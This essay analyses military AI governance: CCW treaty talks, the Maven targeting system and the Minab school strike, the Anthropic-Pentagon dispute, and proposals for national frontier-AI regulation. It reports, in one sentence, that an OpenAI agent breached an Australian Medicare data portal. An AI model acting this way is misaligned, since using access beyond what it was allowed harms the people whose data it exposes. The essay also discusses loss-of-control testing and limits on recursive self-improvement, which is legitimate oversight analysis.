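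Predictability matters because nobody can aim a weapon or estimate its harm without knowing roughly what it will do. Software trained on data can fail in conditions its testers never tried, as Maven's image recognition did in snow. Existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects the user cannot limit, and weapons reviews under Article 36 are meant to identify them. Opponents can therefore argue that a ban on unpredictable weapons would add nothing, though if so, a state would give up very little by agreeing to it. A stronger objection is that nobody has defined how predictable a weapon must be, so a vague ban might cover useful weapons or none at all. Each state now decides this for itself, mostly in unpublished reviews.

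The last premise of the case for a treaty is that existing law can leave no one criminally responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful attack. To convict someone of an unlawful attack on civilians, prosecutors usually have to prove that the accused meant to hit them or, in some courts, was reckless. An officer who launched an approved weapon in good faith neither intended the harm nor acted recklessly, and the programmer wrote the code years earlier. Command responsibility does not apply either, because it covers crimes by subordinates and a machine cannot commit a crime. The counterargument is that the state still owes reparation for violations by its forces, regardless of who was to blame, and that an officer who launches a weapon knowing it to be unreliable is reckless under existing law.

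There is a gap in criminal law, but it is not unique to autonomous weapons. When an ordinary missile's guidance fails, often nobody goes to prison either. A ban would not close this gap for the weapons that stayed legal. Records of what the weapon sensed and why it fired would do more to close it, and national law can require those records without a treaty, as the Senate's draft defence bill would.

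Even if all four premises hold, a treaty still has to change what armies do. A protocol binds only the states that join it. 日本時事新聞 argues that if North Korea, Russia, China and the United States stayed out, Japan would take on duties while its neighbours' weapons went unregulated. Supporters often point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before any army used it in war and has 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. But armies had other ways to do most of what those lasers could do, whereas autonomous weapons are already spreading because armies find them useful.

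Landmines may be a closer comparison. None of those three powers joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, although the United States largely stopped using them. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since withdrawn because of the threat from Russia. So a treaty can somewhat change the behaviour of major powers that don't join, but its members may leave when they feel threatened.

### What the experts agreed

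From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all CCW members, drafted the "elements" of a possible agreement. It adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system much as the ICRC does. According to 日本時事新聞, the description excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the time. A protocol using this description would therefore not cover decision-support software such as Maven when an officer picks the target from its list.

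The elements call for a responsible chain of human command, appropriate limits on targets, duration and area, a way to stop the weapon where feasible, and measures against automation bias. They also state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. This is much more than the states had agreed before, and shows that the United States and Russia will accept fairly concrete language when it is not binding.

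They did not accept the bans. The ICRC complained that the group had only confirmed general principles, and that the final text left out a ban on unpredictable weapons despite broad support for it. Austria blamed a few delegations for fundamental last-minute changes. France listed other gaps: legal review of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, technical standards for testing, and accountability in practice. The United States also wanted more work on when a modification should trigger a new review.

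### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. The CCW works by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state objects. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, notes that critics call this a de facto veto and that the convention has produced no new protocol since 2003.

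Russia used that power on the first morning. It blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they reached a decision in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after talks that ran past their deadline. They had been considering three proposals.

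| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, as committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

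The group now has a mandate to write an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Its report must recommend whether the members should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The states settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate", as the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

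The consensus rule matters more than the change of word. The group must also agree on its 2028 recommendation by consensus, so the United States or Russia can again block a binding protocol. Still, the mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only elements, and the deadline is much earlier than the United States wanted. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it watered-down, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

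Estimates of how many states want a treaty vary with the source and with what is counted as support. The legal news site Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The campaign's own headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, describes all 98 as supporters. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's research arm, Automated Decision Research, gives a larger figure of 130, which covers every state that has expressed general support since the group's monitoring began. It also reports that 76 states are ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership.

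About a dozen states oppose a binding instrument, according to the campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen. All these figures come from one side of the argument, but there is little doubt that most governments favour a treaty. Opinion was more evenly divided among the 26 countries that spoke most at the experts' March session. Of these, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position.

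Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did with the landmine ban and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions after the CCW's consensus rule had held up stronger limits. The UN General Assembly can also start treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. At the September meeting, South Africa, which wants a treaty, cautioned against moving the talks because the CCW brings together states with different security interests and military technology. Outside the CCW, supporters could write the bans they want, but the states whose weapons worry them most would probably not take part.

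### Voluntary declarations and General Assembly votes

The United States launched its own voluntary instrument, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023. Under it, states should conduct legal reviews, test military AI, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. The original text also included a clause calling for human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the United States removed before it opened the declaration for endorsement in November 2023.

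The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and both the United States and China declined. Russia has not joined any of the three.

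This record counts against the American case for voluntary norms. Such norms are quicker to write than a treaty, but the two largest military powers stopped signing the REAIM texts as the texts became more detailed, even though signing created no legal duty.

UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding either, but the votes show where governments stand. In 2025 the Assembly asked CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee went further and called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold reports that 163 states voted for this and 9 abstained, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. China abstained. The resolution leaves open whether the instrument should be binding, which probably helps explain why many more states voted for it than the 98 the campaign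 counted in Geneva.

### What American and Chinese leaders have agreed

The United States and China have reached two narrower understandings directly between their leaders. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their official summaries of the meeting, but there is no treaty, and neither offered a way to verify compliance. The wording covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still interpret radar warnings or recommend a response to a leader with ten minutes to choose. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded a domestic US rule against removing people from such decisions but did not formally withdraw the Lima statement.

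The second understanding is broader and much less clear. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result to CNBC on 20 November, while American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate to negotiate a treaty. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in several ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

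These are very different commitments. Requiring human involvement in any military decision could rule out a warship's automatic anti-missile gun. Requiring it only for the launch of major operations would hardly restrict autonomous weapons, because a general who orders a thousand drones to find their own targets would satisfy the rule. Bessent did not explain what counts as major, or whether a person must approve each strike or only the start of the operation. He mentioned "other safeguards" without describing them.

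The report quotes no agreed text and no Chinese official, so it is evidence of how the US government understands the conversation, but not of what the Chinese government believes it accepted. The understanding would be considerably firmer if a Chinese summary used the same words, as one did in 2024. China's public statements in Geneva are consistent with such an agreement but do not confirm it. In September its delegate supported continuing to develop rules for new military technologies and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not specify how much control a human should have.

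## How government oversight of military AI has worked in practice

American commanders already claim to keep humans involved in the way that Trump and Xi reportedly discussed. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. RTÉ reports that he said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. His claim is about human control, and oversight depends on whether anyone outside his command can check it.

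Two cases from 2026 test the four parts of oversight: a rule, an independent reviewer, access to information and the power to stop a system. One is the targeting in Iran, including a strike that destroyed a school. The other is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military may use Claude.

### How Maven produces a target

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI to the armed forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The programme's main product is a software platform, the Maven Smart System. As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes it, a strike goes roughly like this:

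1. The software puts data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models look for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each. Language models such as Claude answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of these detections.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
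4. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, based on distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. A person picks an option and orders the strike, then watches the result in the same program.

The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that people used to move targets by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the output of the cell of more than 2,000 people used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

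Accounts of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source close to Anthropic said that Claude did not draw up target lists, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*. But according to the Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, Claude proposed targets. Some of this disagreement may be about wording, because flagging a building for an officer's attention is close to proposing it as a target.

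### Review time at 1,000 targets a day

CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The pace later fell to between 300 and 500 a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). According to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

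How long could a person spend on each target? The following is only an illustration, because the number of reviewers is not public:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours each works × 60 ÷ targets

Suppose there were 20 reviewers, as in the exercises, and each worked a 12-hour shift during the first day. They would have 14,400 minutes between them, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If two people had to check every target, each would have about 7 minutes per target. A hundred reviewers would have 72 minutes per target, and 2,000 would have 24 hours. At the later pace of about 400 targets a day, the original 20 would have 36 minutes per target.

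These figures could be far too low for many targets. In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officers explain that fixed sites usually come from lists that CENTCOM has built over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. So analysts may have spent many hours on a particular building, though possibly years earlier.

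But reviewers may not use the time they have. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender proposed in Gaza, and compared his role to a stamp of approval. At that speed, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. Maven's logs might show whether American reviewers took longer, but Al-Monitor reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

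### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Trump at first blamed Iran, but American officials have since said in preliminary findings that the United States was responsible.

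The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a wall had separated the two for about ten years, but a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the school as part of the base. CENTCOM used coordinates from that database. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst had questioned the entry as early as 2019 but the military kept revalidating the school as a target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst's note about the school went unseen because the targeting databases were not connected.

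Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date, according to sources in Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

Whether AI contributed is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources suggested that AI might have prevented it, since an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images could have revealed the school. But in October, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry blamed an overreliance on AI as well as flawed intelligence and outdated images. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call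 in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site.

Palantir denies responsibility, saying there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

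The October account probably deserves more weight than the March ones because it describes what investigators concluded after months of work, although it is a second-hand account of a document the public cannot read. The accounts can also be reconciled. People let a record go out of date, and commanders may then have trusted a fast system that presented the record as current. In that case, Palantir's code could have worked as designed and the inquiry could still be right about overreliance. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof makes a similar point in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), which compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021.

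### Who is investigating

The American military normally assesses a strike in three stages. It finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace it.

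A general from outside CENTCOM, whom the Pentagon has not named, led that investigation and submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. The official said CENTCOM then needed more time because the failures went back years. Hegseth oversees the process, according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November midterm elections, according to Crust News. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

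This inquiry meets parts of the test. The laws of war provide a rule by requiring an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. The investigator came from outside the command that fired the missiles and interviewed the people involved. But the findings went back to that command, which let only a handful of officers see the details. Cohen's sources complained that commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the findings. Nobody outside the chain of command could halt the strikes in the meantime.

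Military analysts may also not be able to report bad news freely. In 2025 a third-stage review by the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The review angered Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat over Minab.

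In its published findings, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to consider the strike an indiscriminate attack by American forces, and so a war crime, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). The mission judged that American forces had acted recklessly by not verifying the target properly. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would use, and the mission had little information from the American side. It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Unlike the mission, the Pentagon's investigator had access to the files but was not independent.

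Secrecy on this scale is avoidable. CENTCOM published a redacted version of its investigation into the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, within seven months of the attack.

Even a full report might not show what the software did. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. CENTCOM's chief technology officer had said that Maven helped identify the targets in that night's raids, which hit more than 85 targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said there was "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) adds that its researchers have read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm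 assessments and found none that investigated the targeting technology.

During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor told reporters that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). An oversight body cannot examine AI's role in a strike if nobody has recorded it, so the record-keeping requirement in the Senate's draft defence bill matters at least as much as its language on human judgement.

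### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the second case, a supplier set the limits on military AI. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". According to CSIS, the Pentagon had accepted these terms before it tried to renegotiate them.

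After the Pentagon adopted its "any lawful use" policy in January 2026, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree to it. Anthropic refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth determined on 3 March that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Other companies had to remove Claude from anything they supplied to the Pentagon. Trump separately told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

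Airwars reports that the military kept using Claude in Iran. This is hard to reconcile with Claude being an urgent security risk, although replacing it would have taken time. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, admitted that the department had depended on one AI supplier for its classified systems and could not easily switch to another.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that in August a federal court in California found the designation under one law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judges Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon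 had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude. They accepted the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and conflicts with the Californian decision. It also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

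### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that the president and Congress should decide how the country fights because they answer to voters, and Amodei does not. Similarly, a missile's manufacturer does not get to approve its targets. A phrase like "lethal autonomous warfare" also needs interpretation, and a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's lawyers to discuss what it means.

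Software makes this worse because its maker may still be able to change it after the sale. Pirate Wires reports that an update crippled AI systems at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and increased the administration's fears about who controls the technology. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) interprets the appeals ruling as confirming that the Pentagon does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

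This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon buy from someone else, as it has done with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, which have all agreed to provide models for its classified networks. It is a weaker argument for a label that forces other contractors to drop Anthropic too. A company's consent to a term means little if it can expect that kind of treatment for refusing.

Anthropic's best argument is that elected representatives have not decided how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. No American statute sets a requirement, so permitting "any lawful use" leaves many choices to the department that wants to use the system. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be the only firm limit. The supplier also knows more than its customer about how its model fails, and has good reason not to sell it for work the model cannot do reliably.

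But a company is a poor substitute for a regulator. Its limits last only as long as its managers and shareholders support them, and a competitor may offer the same service without any. A company also may not know whether its customer obeys its limits. Anthropic had a rule and was independent of the military, but it had no access to the classified record, and Amodei, who ran the company, could not say whether its model had played a part at Minab. Anthropic's prohibitions would not have covered the strike anyway if a person approved it, as Cooper's account implies.

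The government has the stronger argument on principle, because a democracy should not leave the limits on military force to a supplier's terms of service. This is a reason for Congress to write the limits into law, not a reason to have no limits.

### How the other checks performed

Several other institutions can check the military's use of AI, with very different powers.

| Check | Independence | Access to secret records | Power to act |
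|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Separate branch of government | Partial, and often late | Can legislate, cut funds and issue subpoenas |
| Pentagon inspector general | Inside the department, with legal protections | Broad, but the secretary can block some inquiries | Recommends changes |
| Courts | Separate branch of government | Only if a case gets that far | Can overturn a decision |
| Pentagon testing office | Inside the department, separate from weapons buyers | Good, for systems it tests | Reports to the secretary and Congress |
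| Press | Outside government | Leaks and public evidence | None |

Congress has the most power and has achieved little with it so far. More than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth in March about the use of AI in Iran, and some two dozen senators later demanded the Minab findings. Kaine asked for answers by 14 August on how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens once they do. Much of this pressure came from the minority party, which could not issue subpoenas. If the Senate's draft defence bill passes, one clause would be more forceful, freezing much of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he hands over unredacted civilian-harm investigations, including the one on Minab, according to an Associated Press story that WOKV carried.

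The DoD Inspector General has shown that an office inside the Pentagon can publicly criticise the defence secretary. It investigated Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to send non-public information two to four hours before American strikes, and concluded in a published report that this put sensitive information at risk. The investigation did not concern AI, but the same office could examine how Maven's users review targets. Its independence is limited, because the defence secretary can stop an inquiry into sensitive operations if he gives Congress his reasons, and Trump dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025.

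Courts have made the only binding decisions in either case, and those decisions concern a company's rights. The families in Minab would find it much harder to get a hearing. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit rejected a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed, because it regarded the decision to attack as a political question.

These checks mostly work after something has gone wrong, but the Pentagon's testing office can find a fault before anyone dies. It could put outdated records into a trial version of Maven and measure how often the operators notice. A proposed two-thirds cut to the office's budget, reported by the Arms Control Association, would leave it much less able to run such trials, while the Senate framework would give it more systems to test. For the same year as the cut, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system,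 CSIS reports. Congress may reject the cut, but the request shows that the department ranks these systems above testing.

Most of what the public knows about Minab came from journalists. The New York Times matched satellite images and videos to show that a precision strike had hit the school, and CNN revealed the missing third-stage review. But reporters cannot make anyone hand over Maven's logs. They depend on anonymous officials, who may want to protect their own part of the military, and the stories about AI's role changed between March and October.

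The US government controlled both the Minab strike and the investigation into it. Its analysts maintained the database, its officers approved the target, a general it appointed investigated the strike, and its defence secretary decides when others may read the findings. This chain of command establishes who is responsible for the strike, but independent review would require someone outside the chain to see the evidence and publish a judgement without permission from the people under investigation.

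## The case for stronger national regulation and publicly funded safety research

Congress has not set firm limits on military AI or regulated the companies that build frontier models. Supporters of stronger national regulation would start with those companies. They want legal duties for these few developers and public money for the alignment and oversight research that developers have little reason to fund. A government can do both without waiting for other governments to agree.

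Some AI developers also want stronger regulation. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, gives the fullest version of the plan. It outlines five principles for legislation, though it calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the September essay within hours, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that eleven weeks later there were still no new laws.

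### Why companies underfund safety research

Supporters of public funding argue that safety research is a public good. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its producer cannot easily keep from people who have not paid. The argument has four premises.

The first premise is that safety findings spread. A published method for detecting when a model misleads its users works as well for a competitor as for the company that paid for it. The company could keep the method secret, but then every other developer's models would stay less safe. This premise does not hold for all safety research. Training on human feedback grew partly out of alignment research, but it also made chatbots follow instructions well enough to sell, so companies need no subsidy for work like that.

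The second premise is that a developer bears only a small part of the harm its models could do. Call the cost of a piece of research *c*, the harm the company itself would avoid *b*, and the harm everyone would avoid *B*. The company has a financial reason to pay only if *b* is greater than *c*, but society gains whenever *B* is greater than *c*. Companies therefore tend to neglect research for which:

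b < c < B

Suppose a safety research project would cost a company $20 million and prevent $200 million of expected damage, of which the company would have borne $10 million. The company would lose $10 million by doing the research, although society would gain $180 million overall. Lawsuits can narrow this gap by making the company pay for more of the damage.

Third, competition makes companies put capabilities first. A better coding model brings in revenue within weeks, while better oversight may never bring in any. Amodei replies that companies can also compete on safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic has to race towards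 more powerful AI to stay influential, which pushes others to race too. Recruits and customers also can't reward safety work they don't see, so this competition probably does little for unglamorous work such as checking whether a test measures what it should.

The last and weakest of the four premises is that public money would produce research that nobody would otherwise do. The companies have the best models, most of the computing power and many of the best researchers, so a government grant may pay for work on older systems or replace a company's own spending. The argument is most convincing for research that a company cannot credibly do on itself, such as independent tests, or has no reason to share, such as tools that work on every developer's models.

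### What governments spend

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and studies safeguards, put its funding at about £66 million a year in 2025. It also runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund that opened in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Some of this money is private, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. Private money may not make the research worse, but it means that a fund set up to support work companies neglect relies partly on donations from those companies.

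The American equivalent is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and has received roughly $10 million a year. The European Commission's AI Office offered about €9 million in 2025 for outside help evaluating the risks of general-purpose models. China publishes no comparable total. Its AI Safety and Development Association, which began in 2025, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state institutes, so its members' spending on safety is hard to separate from their other spending.

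The British and American institutes together have about $100 million a year. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year, about 6,500 times as much, on capital projects, mostly data centres.

That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because most of the data centres will serve customers rather than train frontier models. For a closer comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, or 50 times the two institutes' combined budgets. Both comparisons leave out charities, universities, other public programmes and, above all, the companies' own safety work. For example, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety.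 If each engineer cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, that transfer alone would match the institutes' combined budgets. Public spending is clearly small, but these figures cannot show whether safety research as a whole gets too little money.

### How the regulatory tools would work

The November outline combines several tools, most of which other industries already use.

First, a company would have to write a **risk assessment** each time it began training a frontier model or started using one internally. The assessment would list the ways the model could do serious harm, estimate how capable the model is likely to be at each, and explain why the company's safeguards are enough. Internal use matters because staff may work with a model for months before the public sees it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that a model can go wrong or be stolen during that time as easily as after release.

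A company's assessment of its own product needs checking. Under the outline, a government agency or a third party it licenses would test each frontier model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. In a typical cyber test, evaluators give a model a set of computer systems to break into and compare its results with those of human experts. Auditors would also simulate attacks on the company to see how well it protects its model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

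Tests assess one model at one time. To see how a company behaves between tests, the outline would place evaluators inside it with "roughly employee-like access" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). They could check, for example, whether staff investigate warnings from their monitoring software. This approach is based on bank supervision, in which government examiners work on site at large banks. Banking also shows the limits of access. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified problems but had not forced the bank to fix them quickly enough.

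**Incident reports** give regulators information that tests don't. Under stronger regulation, companies would have to disclose serious incidents, sharing sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators. Today, companies mostly decide when to report. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A legal reporting deadline would have given the government a chance to respond months earlier.

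The government could also **block a release, an internal deployment or a training run** that posed an unacceptable risk. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train. In September Amodei suggested setting the limit either by capping the compute that companies use for research into new capabilities or by setting capability thresholds, which he now prefers. For example, an agency might decide that a model able to break into well-defended networks on its own needs strong protection against theft. A company whose model was approaching that level would have to improve its security before it could continue. Thresholds therefore reward safety work, whereas a compute cap slows companies regardless of how careful they are.

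The drawback of capability thresholds is that capability is much harder to measure than compute. A threshold depends on a reliable test, and a company might not find out that a model has exceeded it until after the training that the rule was supposed to prevent. This is one reason to combine regulation with public research into better tests. Without them, a regulator would have to either block harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

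Another proposal is a **speed limit** on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. When a company finished a model with significantly greater capabilities, it would have to wait before using the model to help develop the next one. The suggested wait is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has already adopted one of 14 days. If AI cut the time needed to build each generation to 30 days, a company could produce about twelve generations a year without a wait, but only three with a 90-day wait. The rule would need to define "significantly greater", because a company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait.

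**Liability** lets a person or business sue after a model harms them, and the company pays if it caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from such suits, and that liability cannot replace regulation. Both points are sensible, because a court can weigh circumstances that a regulator did not foresee, but the threat of a lawsuit deters the worst outcomes least. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

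Together, the tools would cover all four parts of oversight. The outline would also leave American states free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

### What is already in force

The European Union comes closest, with the AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. It gives a company two days to report that its model contributed to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It also expects companies to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The code is voluntary and Meta refused to sign it, but the act's duties still bind Meta. The European Commission can enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main gap is that the duties apply only if a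 company puts its model on the European market, so a company that kept a model strictly for its own research might avoid them.

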